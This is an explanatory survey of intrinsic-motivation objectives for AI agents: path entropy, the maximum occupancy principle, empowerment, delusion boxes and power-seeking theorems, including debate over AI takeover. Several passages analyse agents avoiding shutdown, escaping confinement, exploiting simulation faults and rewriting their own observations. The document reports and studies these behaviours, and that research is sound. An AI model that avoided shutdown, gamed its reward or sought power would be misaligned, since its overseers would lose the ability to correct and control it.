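In the 2013 io9 interview *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*, Wissner-Gross suggested that intelligence may "emerge from the effort of trying to take control of the world", and specifically of all possible futures. This reverses the usual story, in which a machine first becomes intelligent and then tries to take over the world. He also said that such an AI might be fundamentally opposed to "being boxed", meaning confined by its makers.

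Wissner-Gross gave an example from an early version of the balancing experiment, in which the agent was on a pogo stick. It could "break" the simulation by pushing up and down in a particular pattern. He compared this to an AI escaping from a box to gain freedom of action. It also resembles a shortcut, because the agent exploited a fault in the simulation instead of learning to balance. A reward for open futures therefore doesn't remove the incentive to exploit faults, and may add to it if a fault leads to states the designer meant to rule out.

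When io9 asked whether such an AI would be friendly, Wissner-Gross said there was no universal answer yet. He pointed to trading algorithms, which compete for scarce resources and seem to have become somewhat indifferent to the slower human economy. He also said that agents should cooperate when this gives them more possible futures, as the discs did in the rope puzzle. This offers people limited protection, because the discs cooperated since neither could get the object alone. An agent that could pull both handles would not have needed a partner.

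Wissner-Gross also cited the board game Go, in which the best programs of the time chose the move that preserved the largest fraction of possible wins. This strategy counts only the futures in which the player wins, so it already includes the goal of winning. A chess player who only wanted to keep as many continuations open as possible would have a reason to avoid delivering checkmate, because it ends the game.

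### The maximum occupancy principle

A later proposal, the maximum occupancy principle, defines the objective more carefully and includes dead ends in the theory. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) suggest that agents act to "occupy" as many future paths of actions and states as they can. On this view, food and other rewards are useful because they let an agent keep moving.

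To measure occupancy, they assign a gain C(p) to a step or path with probability p. They require that rarer paths bring a larger gain and that the gain change smoothly with p. They also require additivity, which means that the average gain from a two-step path equals the average gain from the first step plus the average gain from the second. They prove that only one family of functions meets these conditions:

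C(p) = −k ln p, with k > 0

Entropy is the average of this gain. Additivity is restrictive enough to rule out even the simpler rule C(p) = 1 − p. Under that rule, one fair coin toss gives an average gain of 0.5, so two tosses should give 1. But each of the four possible sequences has a probability of 1/4, so the gain is only 0.75. With the logarithm (in base 2), one toss gives 1 and two tosses give 2, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

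The theorem determines how to measure occupancy if one accepts its conditions. It doesn't show whether an AI should maximize occupancy or which actions and states a designer should count.

The value of a state s is the total that the agent expects to collect from there:

V(s) = expected value of Σ γᵗ [α H(A|sₜ) + β H(S′|sₜ, aₜ)]

H(A|sₜ) is the policy entropy at step t, and H(S′|sₜ, aₜ) is the uncertainty about the next state once the agent has chosen its action. α and β weight these two terms, and γ is the discount factor. An agent that looked only one step ahead would act at random and soon starve. Because the objective also counts later steps, the agent has a reason to act predictably for a while, for example by walking straight to food, so that it can act freely afterwards.

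The value of the best policy satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it:

V*(s) = α ln Σₐ exp{[β H(S′|s, a) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) V*(s′)] / α}

The outer sum runs over the available actions and the inner sum over the possible next states. The best policy picks each action with a probability proportional to its exponential term. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that the equation has only one solution, and that a program can find it by starting from arbitrary values and repeatedly recalculating the right-hand side.

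### Why the agent avoids death

An absorbing state is one that the agent can never leave, such as death. The only action there is to stay, so the agent can collect no more entropy, and the state's value is zero. The agent therefore avoids death without an explicit penalty.

The agent's survival instinct is stronger when it has more harmless actions to choose from. Suppose that α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.9, and that at every step the agent has eight harmless actions and one fatal one. If the harmless actions always return it to the same situation, the Bellman equation gives a value of about 20.8, and the agent picks the fatal action about once in a billion steps. With only one harmless action and one fatal one, the value falls to about 1.8, and the agent picks the fatal action about 16% of the time. Raising γ to 0.99 reduces that probability to about 3%.

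Permanent shutdown would also be an absorbing state. An agent with many options would avoid it for the same reason it avoids starving, unless the designer changed the objective.

### Agents that dance and keep pets

In most of their simulations, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues set α = 1 and β = 0, so that only the agent's own choices count. They compared the agent with a reward-seeker that earned points for staying alive. To match the two agents' average lifetimes, they made the reward-seeker take some actions at random.

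| Simulation | Maximum occupancy agent | Reward-seeking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Four rooms, each with food in a corner | Regularly visited all four rooms | Stayed near one food source most of the time |
| A mouse with one food source and a cat chasing it | Led the cat round an obstacle in both directions about equally often | Went clockwise about 90% of the time |
| A cart with a pole, which ends if the pole tilts more than 36° | Swung the pole from side to side as if dancing | Kept the pole nearly upright |
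| A four-legged body, which ends if it falls or rises too high | Walked, jumped and spun, and travelled far | Made much shorter trips and often stayed in place |

When energy ran low in the four rooms, the maximum occupancy agent headed for food with little or no variation. The mouse, when close to starving, also took more risks with the cat. The experiment with the four-legged body used soft actor-critic, the algorithm with an entropy bonus, and set the task reward to zero.

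Unsurprisingly, an agent optimized for variety behaves more variably than one optimized for survival. Matching their lifetimes shows that an agent can behave variably and still survive, but the reward-seeker would probably have lived longer without the added random actions.

The designer's choices still matter. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues write that absorbing states define "what not to do" for the agent. Their cart moves around while keeping its pole within 36° of upright because a larger tilt ends the simulation, whereas Wissner-Gross and Freer's cart held its pole upright even though the pole was free to hang.

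Another simulation included a pet that moved at random and a fence that the agent could open or close with a lever. With β = 0, the agent left the fence open only about half the time, and the pet remained mostly confined. With β = 1, the agent kept the fence open nearly all the time. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism, because the agent gives up some of its own choices to let the pet move freely. But the pet's location counted as part of the agent's state, so the pet's random movements added to the agent's entropy. The agent would have gained just as much from a ball that moved in the same way.

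A positive β also brings back the noisy-television problem. When movement in one room was random regardless of what the agent did, agents with a larger β spent more time there. Agents that gave more weight to the future spent less time in that room because they could not reliably get food there. In a version of the cart simulation where controls sometimes failed on one side, a larger β drew the agent to that side, which could shorten its life considerably.

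Setting β to zero removes the reward for noise, but the agent can still gain reward without creating any new outcome. If a designer adds a second button that does exactly what the first does, choosing between them at random increases policy entropy. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues consider measuring the agent's choices against a default policy, which would remove the preference for states with more actions. They reject this because that preference is part of what they mean by occupancy. Empowerment avoids both problems, since neither noise nor a duplicate button increases what an agent's actions can determine.

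### When the agent cannot see everything

The 2024 agents knew the complete state of their environment. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) extends the principle to agents that can observe only part of the state and hold probabilistic beliefs about the rest, which they update after each observation. The value then depends on both what the agent can observe and its beliefs.

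They tested the idea in a 5 × 5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners. Each source emptied and refilled at random, and the agent had to visit it to see whether it contained food. Every step used one unit of energy. Food restored up to 15 units, and the agent could store at most 30. An agent with no energy left could not move again.

The maximum occupancy agent explored widely when it had more than about 15 units of energy and headed for food when it had less. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compared it with an agent based on active inference, a theory in which agents seek states they prefer and observations that reduce their uncertainty. The active inference agent's only preference was to avoid running out of energy.

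The maximum occupancy agent travelled between the two food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, compared with 3.8 times for an active inference agent whose randomness was set to give it similar policy entropy and a comparable lifespan. Less random versions of the active inference agent lived longer but settled beside one source. An empowerment-based agent also stayed close to one source, but it looked only five steps ahead, which was too short to reach the corner with the other source.

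Mylonas and Moreno-Bote say that their agent combines exploration and survival without any parameter to tune, although they chose the discount factor and set β to zero for simplicity. They also cite Kiefer's *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025), which treats active inference and the maximum occupancy principle as ways of maximizing entropy under constraints. The main difference is that the constraint that keeps the agent alive is explicit in active inference but implicit in the maximum occupancy principle's absorbing states. Either way, the designer has to decide what counts as death. If only an empty energy store counts, nothing in the objective protects anyone other than the agent.

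### Physical entropy is a different goal

Wissner-Gross and Freer use thermodynamic terms and present their idea as a way of maximizing entropy production over time. This makes it easy to confuse path entropy with physical entropy, which rises when fuel burns or heat spreads. Maximizing one can require the opposite action from maximizing the other. A car with a full tank can reach many towns, so an agent that wants to keep its futures open has a reason to save the petrol. An agent rewarded for raising physical entropy could set fire to the petrol, because that disperses the energy at least as well as driving does.

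Forum commenters discussing the 2013 work thought that maximizing entropy would give an agent a competitive advantage. An agent that maximizes the number of carbon atoms has to leave the carbon intact, whereas an entropy maximizer can use it as fuel. One commenter expected the entropy maximizer to win a contest between the two, other things being equal. Physical entropy is a dangerous goal for an AI for the same reason, since living things, buildings and food stores are all matter that it could use up. An agent that maximizes path entropy might also do harm, by hoarding fuel that people need.

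Effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to advance faster, bases part of its case on physical entropy. Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, cite the physicist Jeremy England's work on dissipative adaptation, a process in which matter reorganises itself to extract energy from its surroundings. They conclude that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and converts it into entropy. The movement aims to follow this "will of the universe" by helping civilization and intelligence grow, with "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". But a physical tendency doesn't determine what people should value. The *Notes* also describe the aim as turning free energy into "utility", which is a different goal from producing entropy. A fire that destroys a city, for example, produces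 plenty of entropy and very little utility.

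## Empowerment: rewarding an agent for what it could do

Empowerment resembles path entropy, but it measures only the variety that an agent's own actions can produce and its sensors can detect. The computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as a goal for animals and machines with no particular task.

Simulated agents that maximise empowerment balance poles and ride bicycles without any task reward, and random noise does not distract them. But empowerment gives an agent only an indirect reason to learn. An agent that measures empowerment at its own sensors could also get the highest possible score by using a delusion box, a device that lets it choose its own sensor readings.

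### The definition and the reasons for it

Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no bottle to open. They would also rather be rich than poor and free than in prison. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, suggest that these preferences have preparedness in common. Someone who keeps many options open is ready for needs that they can't yet foresee, and empowerment is an attempt to measure those options in bits:

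empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

A is the agent's action, or a sequence of n actions, and S′ is what its sensors register afterwards. The maximum is over all probability distributions p(a) from which the agent could choose its actions. Engineers call this quantity the channel capacity, the most information that a channel such as a telephone line can carry. Here the agent sends a message with its actions and reads it with its sensors, and the environment determines how much information gets through.

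The agent uses the random actions in the formula to calculate how much it could affect from each state, but does not carry them out. It then moves towards the state with the highest value. In a maze, it may stop there and do nothing more.

Klyubin and colleagues argued that natural selection gives too little feedback to prepare an animal for every situation. They suggested that animals might instead have a general sense of which situations are good to be in. Such a measure would have three properties:

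- It is local, so an agent can calculate it from what its actions do nearby.
- It is universal, so the same formula applies to money in a bank account, rank among chimpanzees and the sugar around a bacterium.
- It is task-independent, so nobody has to specify a goal.

An agent has zero empowerment if its actions change nothing it can sense. The theory treats this as equivalent to death, so an agent that maximises empowerment has a reason to stay alive. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that the research has not established whether animals behave this way.

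### A robot on a grid

If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results the agent can reach. Suppose a robot on a grid can stay in place or move north, south, east or west, and its sensors detect its position. If it moves into a wall, it stays where it is. The table shows its empowerment over two steps.

| Starting position | Cells it can reach | Empowerment |
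|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Corner of a large room | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| Middle of a long corridor, one cell wide | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| Dead end of the corridor | 3 | 1.58 bits |

The robot has 25 two-step sequences, but some lead to the same cell. For example, going north and then south has the same result as staying put twice. On the open floor, choosing all 25 sequences with equal probability gives only 3.54 bits, because the robot ends in its starting cell too often. The maximum of 3.70 bits requires probabilities that make all 13 cells equally likely.

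Klyubin and colleagues first illustrated the measure in a maze of 10 × 10 cells. Empowerment over five steps ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, which corresponds to between 11 and 46 reachable cells. Cells with high empowerment tended to have a short average distance to the rest of the maze, although the calculation covered only five steps.

Another of their experiments put a box in the middle of an open grid. When the agent could push the box and see where it was, empowerment was highest near the box, because different routes to the same cell could leave the box in different places. When the agent could push the box but not see it, the box made no difference to its empowerment, because the agent couldn't detect the changes it made by pushing. An immovable box lowered empowerment nearby by blocking the agent's path, whether or not the agent could see it.

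### Variety that the agent controls

The formula for mutual information shows how empowerment is related to entropy:

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′|A)

The first term measures the variety in what the agent may observe. The second measures the variety due to chance, which remains even when the agent's action is known. Suppose a gale carries the robot to one of 13 cells at random, whatever it tries to do. The entropy of its position is 3.70 bits, as on the open floor, but its empowerment is 3.70 − 3.70 = 0 bits.

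In *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, Kiefer describes empowerment as maximizing the variety of observations while keeping them controllable. The formula can also be written as H(A) − H(A|S′), which favours a wide choice of actions as long as the agent's action can be inferred from the result.

Kiefer points out that the maximum occupancy principle can approximate empowerment if its weight β is negative, which penalises uncertainty about the next state. The match is not exact, because the principle would still reward the agent for choosing at random between two buttons that do the same thing.

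The two objectives also differ in whether they could make death attractive to an agent. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues modelled death as a state in which nothing more happens. Kiefer objects that a real body decays, which raises entropy, so an agent that simply maximised entropy should find death attractive unless its objective distinguished the agent from its surroundings. Decay would not attract an agent that maximised empowerment, because a dead agent has no control over it.

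In *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023) connect empowerment to causal entropic forces. They let the agent choose one action and measure how much it affects the whole path that follows. The result resembles Wissner-Gross and Freer's force, but it excludes variety in the path caused by later random pushes.

### How to calculate it

When actions have uncertain results, a program has to search for the best p(a). The standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts by giving every action equal probability, measures how far each action's results differ from the average results, and raises the probability of the actions that differ most. It then recalculates the average and repeats until p(a) barely changes.

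Suppose one button always turns a lamp red, a second always turns it green, and a third produces either colour with equal probability. With equal weights, the mutual information is 0.67 bits. The first two buttons each differ from the average by 1 bit and the third by 0 bits, so the algorithm doubles the weights of the first two relative to the third, giving probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. The mutual information rises to 0.8 bits, and another round raises it to 0.89 bits. As the third button's share keeps shrinking, the mutual information approaches 1 bit, which is the agent's empowerment.

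This works for small problems, but the number of action sequences grows exponentially with their length. A robot with five moves has 3,125 sequences of five steps and almost 10 million sequences of ten. One shortcut, called impoverished empowerment, keeps only the few sequences that contribute most and extends those.

For larger problems, engineers can train a neural network to guess the agent's action from the result. If q(a|s′) is the probability that the network gives to the action the agent actually took, then

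I(A; S′) ≥ H(A) + average of log₂ q(a|s′)

This is called a variational bound. Suppose the agent chooses among eight behaviours with equal probability, so H(A) is 3 bits. The bound is 3 bits if the network always identifies the behaviour with certainty, and zero if it gives each behaviour a probability of 1/8 regardless of the result. The agent can raise the bound by practising behaviours that are easier to tell apart. But the bound may be well below the true value if the network guesses badly.

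The third approach assumes that the agent's pushes are small. Tiomkin and colleagues calculate how much a slight push now would change the system's later state, and approximate the relationship with a straight line. The problem then separates into independent channels, one for each direction in which the agent can move the system:

empowerment = max Σ ½ log₂(1 + ρᵢPᵢ)

Here ρᵢ is how strongly the system responds in direction i, relative to the noise, and Pᵢ is the power the agent puts into that direction. The maximum is over all ways of dividing a fixed total power among the directions.

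The total power available can change which state the agent prefers. Suppose a system responds in one direction in state X, with ρ = 15, and in two directions in state Y, each with ρ = 3. With 1 unit of power, X gives 2 bits and Y gives 1.32, so the agent prefers X. With 10 units, X gives 3.62 bits and Y gives 4, so it prefers Y. Salge and colleagues found such a reversal with a simulated pendulum. With a weak motor, the agent swung the pendulum up and balanced it. With a stronger one, the agent could leave it hanging, because it had enough force to reach the other positions from there.

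The designer must also decide how precisely the agent's sensors can distinguish results. With perfectly precise sensors and continuous movements, any two actions have different results and empowerment can be infinite. Programs therefore add noise to the calculation. With too little noise, nearly every state gets the maximum score, and with too much, the results of different actions become hard to distinguish.

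### Balancing without a reward

*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) tested empowerment on three simulated control problems. The agents knew how each system would respond to their actions but received no reward for solving the problem.

The first was a pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it in a single swing. The agent considered 125 sequences of three actions, swung the pendulum back and forth to build up energy, and then balanced it upright. Its movements were close to the best possible solution, which the researchers calculated by giving another program the explicit goal of reaching the top quickly.

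The second problem was riding a bicycle. A bicycle that leaned more than 12 degrees counted as fallen. After that, no action had any effect, so empowerment was zero. The agent stayed upright from a wide range of starting positions, and in many of the cases where it fell, no rider could have recovered.

The third was the acrobot, a model of a gymnast who hangs from a bar and can bend only at the hips. The agent swung up into a handstand and held it. Jung and colleagues had given it a ready-made balancing action from conventional control theory, but this action worked only near the handstand, so the agent still had to get there without it.

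Tiomkin and colleagues later used their straight-line approximation to balance a similar double pendulum without that ready-made action. They also balanced a single pendulum and a pole on a moving cart. For the single pendulum, the agent looked only half a second ahead but kept adding energy for about 13 seconds until the pendulum reached the top. Its controller was given the equations of motion, so these experiments tested whether empowerment produces useful behaviour, but not whether an agent can discover how a system works.

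Like Wissner-Gross and Freer, Tiomkin and colleagues attribute the balancing to how easily a slight push can move an upright pendulum to other positions.

Balancing a pendulum is a favourable test because the state people want is also the one that gives the agent the most control. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that an empowerment-seeking agent would fail if the task were to hold the pendulum at some other angle. They consider that task unnatural, but many useful jobs also require an agent to give up options, such as delivering a parcel to a dead end.

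### How far ahead to look

Empowerment also depends on the horizon. Suppose the grid robot stands in the middle of a closed room of 3 × 3 cells. With a one-step horizon, it can reach five cells, the same as on the open floor, so a robot that maximizes empowerment has no reason to prefer being outside. With two steps, it can reach nine cells in the room and 13 on the open floor, so its empowerment is higher outside.

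An agent with a short horizon can miss both dangers and opportunities. The agent in the box experiment had no reason to approach the box until it was close enough to reach and push the box within the horizon. A cliff just outside the horizon would not affect the score either.

A long horizon can also make the scores useless by making them all equal. With four steps, the robot in the closed room can reach all nine cells from any of them, so every cell has the same empowerment and the robot has no reason to move. When an agent can do everything from everywhere, it has no preference between places, a problem Salge and colleagues call the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods".

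An agent that always takes the step with the highest immediate empowerment can also get stuck. In a maze, it may settle in a fairly open area and never cross a narrow passage to a larger one. The pendulum avoids this problem because its momentum carries it through states with less empowerment to states with more.

Jung and colleagues give an example in which the horizon is just long enough. A simulated taxi on a 5 × 5 grid picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. With a three-step horizon, empowerment rises near a waiting passenger, and near the destination when the passenger is in the car, because the taxi can do something there that it can't do elsewhere. The increase is particularly large at the destination, partly because delivering the passenger ends the round and the simulation then moves the taxi back to the centre of the grid. The agent's score therefore includes an irrelevant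 ability to trigger a reset.

### Ready for which tasks?

Salge and colleagues proposed that maximising empowerment would prepare an AI for a range of later goals. Schneider and colleagues tried a version of this idea in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training With Empowerment* (2025), training agents to maximise empowerment before giving them a task. They reported that maximising empowerment over a long horizon was a data-efficient way to prepare agents to learn later tasks.

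Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, examine when the idea holds mathematically. They first separate two quantities that researchers often confuse. Potential empowerment is how much an agent could control from a state, as in the 2005 definition. Effective empowerment is how much it does control with a particular set of behaviours, or skills. A hiker who stays on a peak with trails leading down on every side has high potential empowerment. The hiker turns it into effective empowerment by choosing a trail and setting off.

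Ji and colleagues know of no method that maximises potential empowerment in complex, continuous environments. The methods that work in such environments train skills that are easy to tell apart, so they maximise effective empowerment.

Their first theorem proves an older conjecture that states with high empowerment are central. Each skill gives a probability distribution over the states where the agent may end up. Imagine one reference distribution that is as close as possible to all of these. Potential empowerment equals the distance from the reference to the farthest skill:

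empowerment = min over q of max over p of KL(p, q)

Here p is a distribution that the agent can achieve, q is the reference, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the robot in the corridor, the best reference gives each of the five reachable cells a probability of 1/5. If the robot is certain to reach a particular cell, the divergence from this reference is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, which matches the table.

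This kind of centre can be away from the middle of the map. In one simulated grid, a key at the end of a hallway opened extra areas. The agent picked up the key and then went to the middle of the room, because being there with the key was the most central state. In another grid, a narrow door joined two halves of a room. The middle of each half and the door all had high empowerment when the agent gave little weight to the future, but the door stood out when the agent gave the future more weight.

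Ji and colleagues then ask how well an agent can serve a goal it learns only later. They assign each state a random reward, with no state more likely than any other to be valuable, and let the agent pick its best skill. When the number of states is finite, the average reward has a guaranteed minimum that rises in proportion to the mutual information between skill and outcome.

A higher minimum doesn't mean the agent will do better. Suppose an agent has 1 bit of empowerment in one state, where it can reliably reach either of two outcomes. In another state it has 0.83 bits, because it can aim at any of three outcomes but hits the right one only 85% of the time and otherwise lands on one of the other two. If the rewards are independent and follow a standard bell curve, the agent earns 0.56 on average in the first state and 0.66 in the second. The state with less empowerment is the better place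 to wait, because having a third outcome to choose from raises the average reward by more than the missed aims lower it.

The guarantee does not hold for continuous states. Ji and colleagues prove that an agent can have unlimited empowerment while all its skills earn almost the same reward, because the outcomes are distinguishable but nearly identical. A robot that can put a pen in any of 1,024 places on a desk has 10 bits of empowerment, while one that can only decide whether to call an ambulance has 1 bit. Even with few states, the guarantee fails if some outcomes are much more likely to matter than others. Empowerment depends on how many distinguishable outcomes an agent can produce, regardless of their importance, so a designer who cares about particular outcomes has to specify them separately.

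### Does empowerment encourage learning?

Salge and colleagues state that empowerment is not meant to drive exploration. A curious agent looks for things it doesn't know, whereas an empowerment-seeking agent that knows little about its surroundings is satisfied as long as it believes it has a lot of control.

The agent can only calculate empowerment with its own model of the world, and ignorance can make it underestimate what it could do. Suppose one button turns a lamp red and another turns it blue, but the agent doesn't know which is which and considers both arrangements equally likely. Under its model, either button has a 50% chance of turning the lamp red, so it calculates its empowerment as zero. After pressing one button, it knows how both work and calculates its empowerment as 1 bit.

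Learning has therefore increased the agent's empowerment, but the agent could not have predicted this from the formula, which measures control under its current model. If another lamp that it already understood offered 0.5 bits, it would go there instead. In this example, maximising empowerment makes the agent avoid what it doesn't know. Salge and colleagues suggest that an agent might explore if it also predicted how learning would change its model, but the basic formula doesn't include this prediction.

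Jung and colleagues' most impressive result on learning used such an addition. They gave an empowerment-based agent a pendulum it knew almost nothing about and compared it with RMAX, a standard algorithm that explores and pursues an external goal. The goal gave useful feedback only in a small region around the upright position, so rewards were sparse. The empowerment-based agent settled into steady behaviour after three episodes of 500 steps each. RMAX took between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how finely it divided up the possible states, but ended with somewhat better performance.

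The agent explored because Jung and colleagues raised the score of actions whose results it could not predict well:

adjusted score = c + u(log₂ N − c)

Here c is the empowerment that the agent expects after the action, N is the number of action sequences, and u rises from 0 to 1 with the model's uncertainty. With 125 sequences, the highest possible score is 6.97 bits. If an action leads to a state with 3 bits of empowerment and u is 0.5, its adjusted score is 4.98 bits. As the model improves, u falls and the adjusted score approaches c. The bonus therefore led the agent to explore, while empowerment helped it concentrate on the region that mattered.

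The empowerment-based agent also used a model that generalised smoothly from a few examples, whereas RMAX had to visit its grid cells one by one. This probably accounts for some of the difference in speed. RMAX also had to find the goal, while the empowerment-based agent could ignore it because the upright position happened to give it the most control.

People seem to explore partly to gain options. Brändle and colleagues (2023), in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, analysed data from 29,493 players of *Little Alchemy 2*, who begin with four elements and combine them to create up to 720 objects. Players tried combinations that were likely to work, but they also favoured objects that would let them make many more. This preference disappeared in a version of the game without recognisable meanings, where players couldn't use their knowledge of things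 like water and fire to guess which objects would be useful. Empowerment guided the players' exploration when they already had a good model, which is consistent with the theory. The study doesn't show that a desire for empowerment would lead anyone to build such a model from nothing.

### An empowerment-seeker with a delusion box

Ring and Orseau introduced the delusion box, which lets an agent rewrite its own observations, but they did not consider an agent that seeks empowerment. We can derive how such an agent would respond from the definition of empowerment, without an experiment.

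Let O be the agent's observation after it acts, and let |O| be the number of different observations that its sensors can deliver. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the observation, and that entropy is highest when all observations are equally likely, so

I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O|A) ≤ H(O) ≤ log₂ |O|

Now suppose the agent can program the box to show it any observation it likes. Its choice of program determines what it sees, so H(O|A) is zero. If it chooses each possible observation with equal probability, H(O) is log₂ |O|. Its empowerment is therefore

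log₂ |O| − 0 = log₂ |O|

which is the maximum. No honest environment could give it more. If the agent sees through a camera with 1,000 black or white pixels, the box offers 1,000 bits, compared with 3.70 bits for two steps on the open floor.

The knowledge-seeker mostly ignores the box because it can't learn from information that it planted. The empowerment-seeker values the box because it completely controls the observations that it plants there. A box that produced random static could satisfy the entropy-seeker forever but would be worthless to the empowerment-seeker.

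Because empowerment measures what the agent could do, the agent only needs to be able to use the box. If the box were in one room of a house, the agent would go to that room and stay there. In Ring and Orseau's version, the box is always between the agent and the world, so every state in which the box works has the maximum score. The agent would then have a reason to protect itself and the box, but no reason to prefer one of these states to another. An agent that maximised effective empowerment would have to write false observations, which would blind it to the world.

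Salge and colleagues describe a milder case. If an agent's sensors also record every action it has taken, each sequence of actions produces a different reading. Empowerment is then at its maximum everywhere, even if the actions change nothing else. For a robot with five moves and a five-step horizon, that maximum is 11.6 bits.

Designers can avoid this shortcut by defining empowerment over states of the world instead of observations, as Tiomkin and colleagues and Ji and colleagues do. Showing the robot a false picture of the kitchen doesn't move it there, so the box no longer adds to its empowerment. But outside a simulation, an agent has to infer the state of the world with a model, which it usually learns through the same sensors. If it learned while the box was running, it might mistake control over the picture for control over the kitchen. The designer therefore needs a model that stays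 accurate even when the agent would gain from an inaccurate one.

The designer also has to choose which parts of the world count toward empowerment. If every physical detail counts, an agent that can write one megabyte to a memory chip controls 8 million bits, which would make the chip more attractive than any room. Counting only the positions of people and furniture would remove that shortcut, but it would give the agent a reason to control where people are.

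This becomes more serious when two agents share an environment, because their actions affect each other's empowerment. Salge and colleagues describe simulations by Philippe Capdepuy in which agents that each maximised their own empowerment sometimes all ended up with high empowerment. In other simulations, one agent could gain empowerment only if another lost it.

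## Why almost any goal favours power, as a warning and as a proposal

An agent can seek power even if nobody rewards it for empowerment. Money, tools and staying switched on help with nearly every goal, so agents with very different goals may all seek them. Researchers call this instrumental convergence and mostly treat it as a warning about advanced AI. The warning is more serious for an agent that maximises its own empowerment, because power is its final goal.

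The forum writer Jacob Cannell draws a hopeful conclusion from the same premise. If power serves almost every goal, an AI could help people by giving them power, without learning what they want to do with it. The main weakness of his proposal is that people often have to give up power to get what they want, and an AI that maximised their power would have a reason to stop them.

### A measure of power

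Stephen Omohundro described an early version of instrumental convergence in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known statement of it in 2012. Bostrom argued that some intermediate aims raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals, and that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the idea into mathematics. They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, on average, over a range of possible goals:

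POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

The reward function R assigns a reward to every state, and the average is over a chosen distribution of such functions. V*(s) is the largest discounted total reward an agent can collect starting from state s. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't influence. The fraction in front converts the total into an average per step.

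Suppose an agent stands at a fork. One path leads to shutdown, a state it can never leave. The other leads to a hall with n doors, where it must choose a room and stay there for good. Each state has a reward drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The average reward in shutdown is 0.5 per step, so its POWER is 0.5. From the hall, the agent can choose the room with the highest reward. That reward averages n/(n + 1), so the hall's POWER is n/(n + 1). An agent that cares mainly about the long run should choose shutdown only when shutdown has the highest reward of the n + 1 states where it could end up.

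| Rooms | POWER of the hall | POWER of shutdown | Chance that shutdown is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 33% |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 10% |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1% |

The agent in this example has no survival instinct. It avoids shutdown because its favourite place is probably somewhere else.

Turner and colleagues take any reward function and count how many ways of reassigning its rewards among the states favour each state, so their theorems don't require rewards to be random. Suppose the rewards 3, 2 and 1 are assigned to shutdown and two rooms. Two of the six possible orders make shutdown the best state, and four make one of the rooms the best. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and the first room turns each order that favours shutdown into one that favours that room. The second room is best in the other two orders.

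### What the theorems require

The theorems cover agents that follow an optimal policy in an environment with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. Comparing two actions at any discount factor also requires a symmetry in which swapping the labels of some pairs of states makes the agent's options after the first action include all its options after the second. For the first action to be optimal at least as often as the second, the agent must also have no other way to reach the states that these actions lead to.

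Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this symmetry is hard to find, so they prove a more widely applicable result for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. That average depends only on the state or cycle the agent ends up in. Most reward functions lead the agent to avoid ending up in any particular state if it has several others to choose from. Since an agent can't leave shutdown, most reward functions make it avoid shutdown altogether. In the video game *Pac-Man*, most reward functions favour escaping the ghosts, even though most of them look nothing like the game's score.

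"Most" means most ways of rearranging the rewards, which may differ from most of the goals that developers would give an AI. An action that leads to more power also isn't always better. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent chooses between a state with a POWER of 3/4 and one with a POWER of 2/3. The state with less POWER is the better choice with probability 2/3, because going to the other one is usually a detour.

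POWER also differs from empowerment, which counts the outcomes an agent can bring about. Turner and colleagues compare two environments in which an agent has the same empowerment at every horizon. Only one of them lets the agent choose an intermediate state without limiting its choice of a later one. POWER is higher in that environment because the agent can satisfy a goal that rewards both states. Turner and colleagues believe a modified version of empowerment could also capture this difference.

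### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such results support fears of an AI takeover. He argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that the leading theorems face five challenges, and he discusses three problems with Turner and colleagues' argument in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026).

Thorstad first argues that although power may help with many goals, it doesn't follow that agents with those goals will pursue it, let alone pursue it until humanity is permanently disempowered. Money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

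One problem is that the theorems concern avoiding shutdown, which is very different from seizing control. Turner and colleagues only conjecture a link between the two, that far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who also finds that superintelligent agents may favour keeping options open. But Gallow argues that disempowering people could close off options, for example by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

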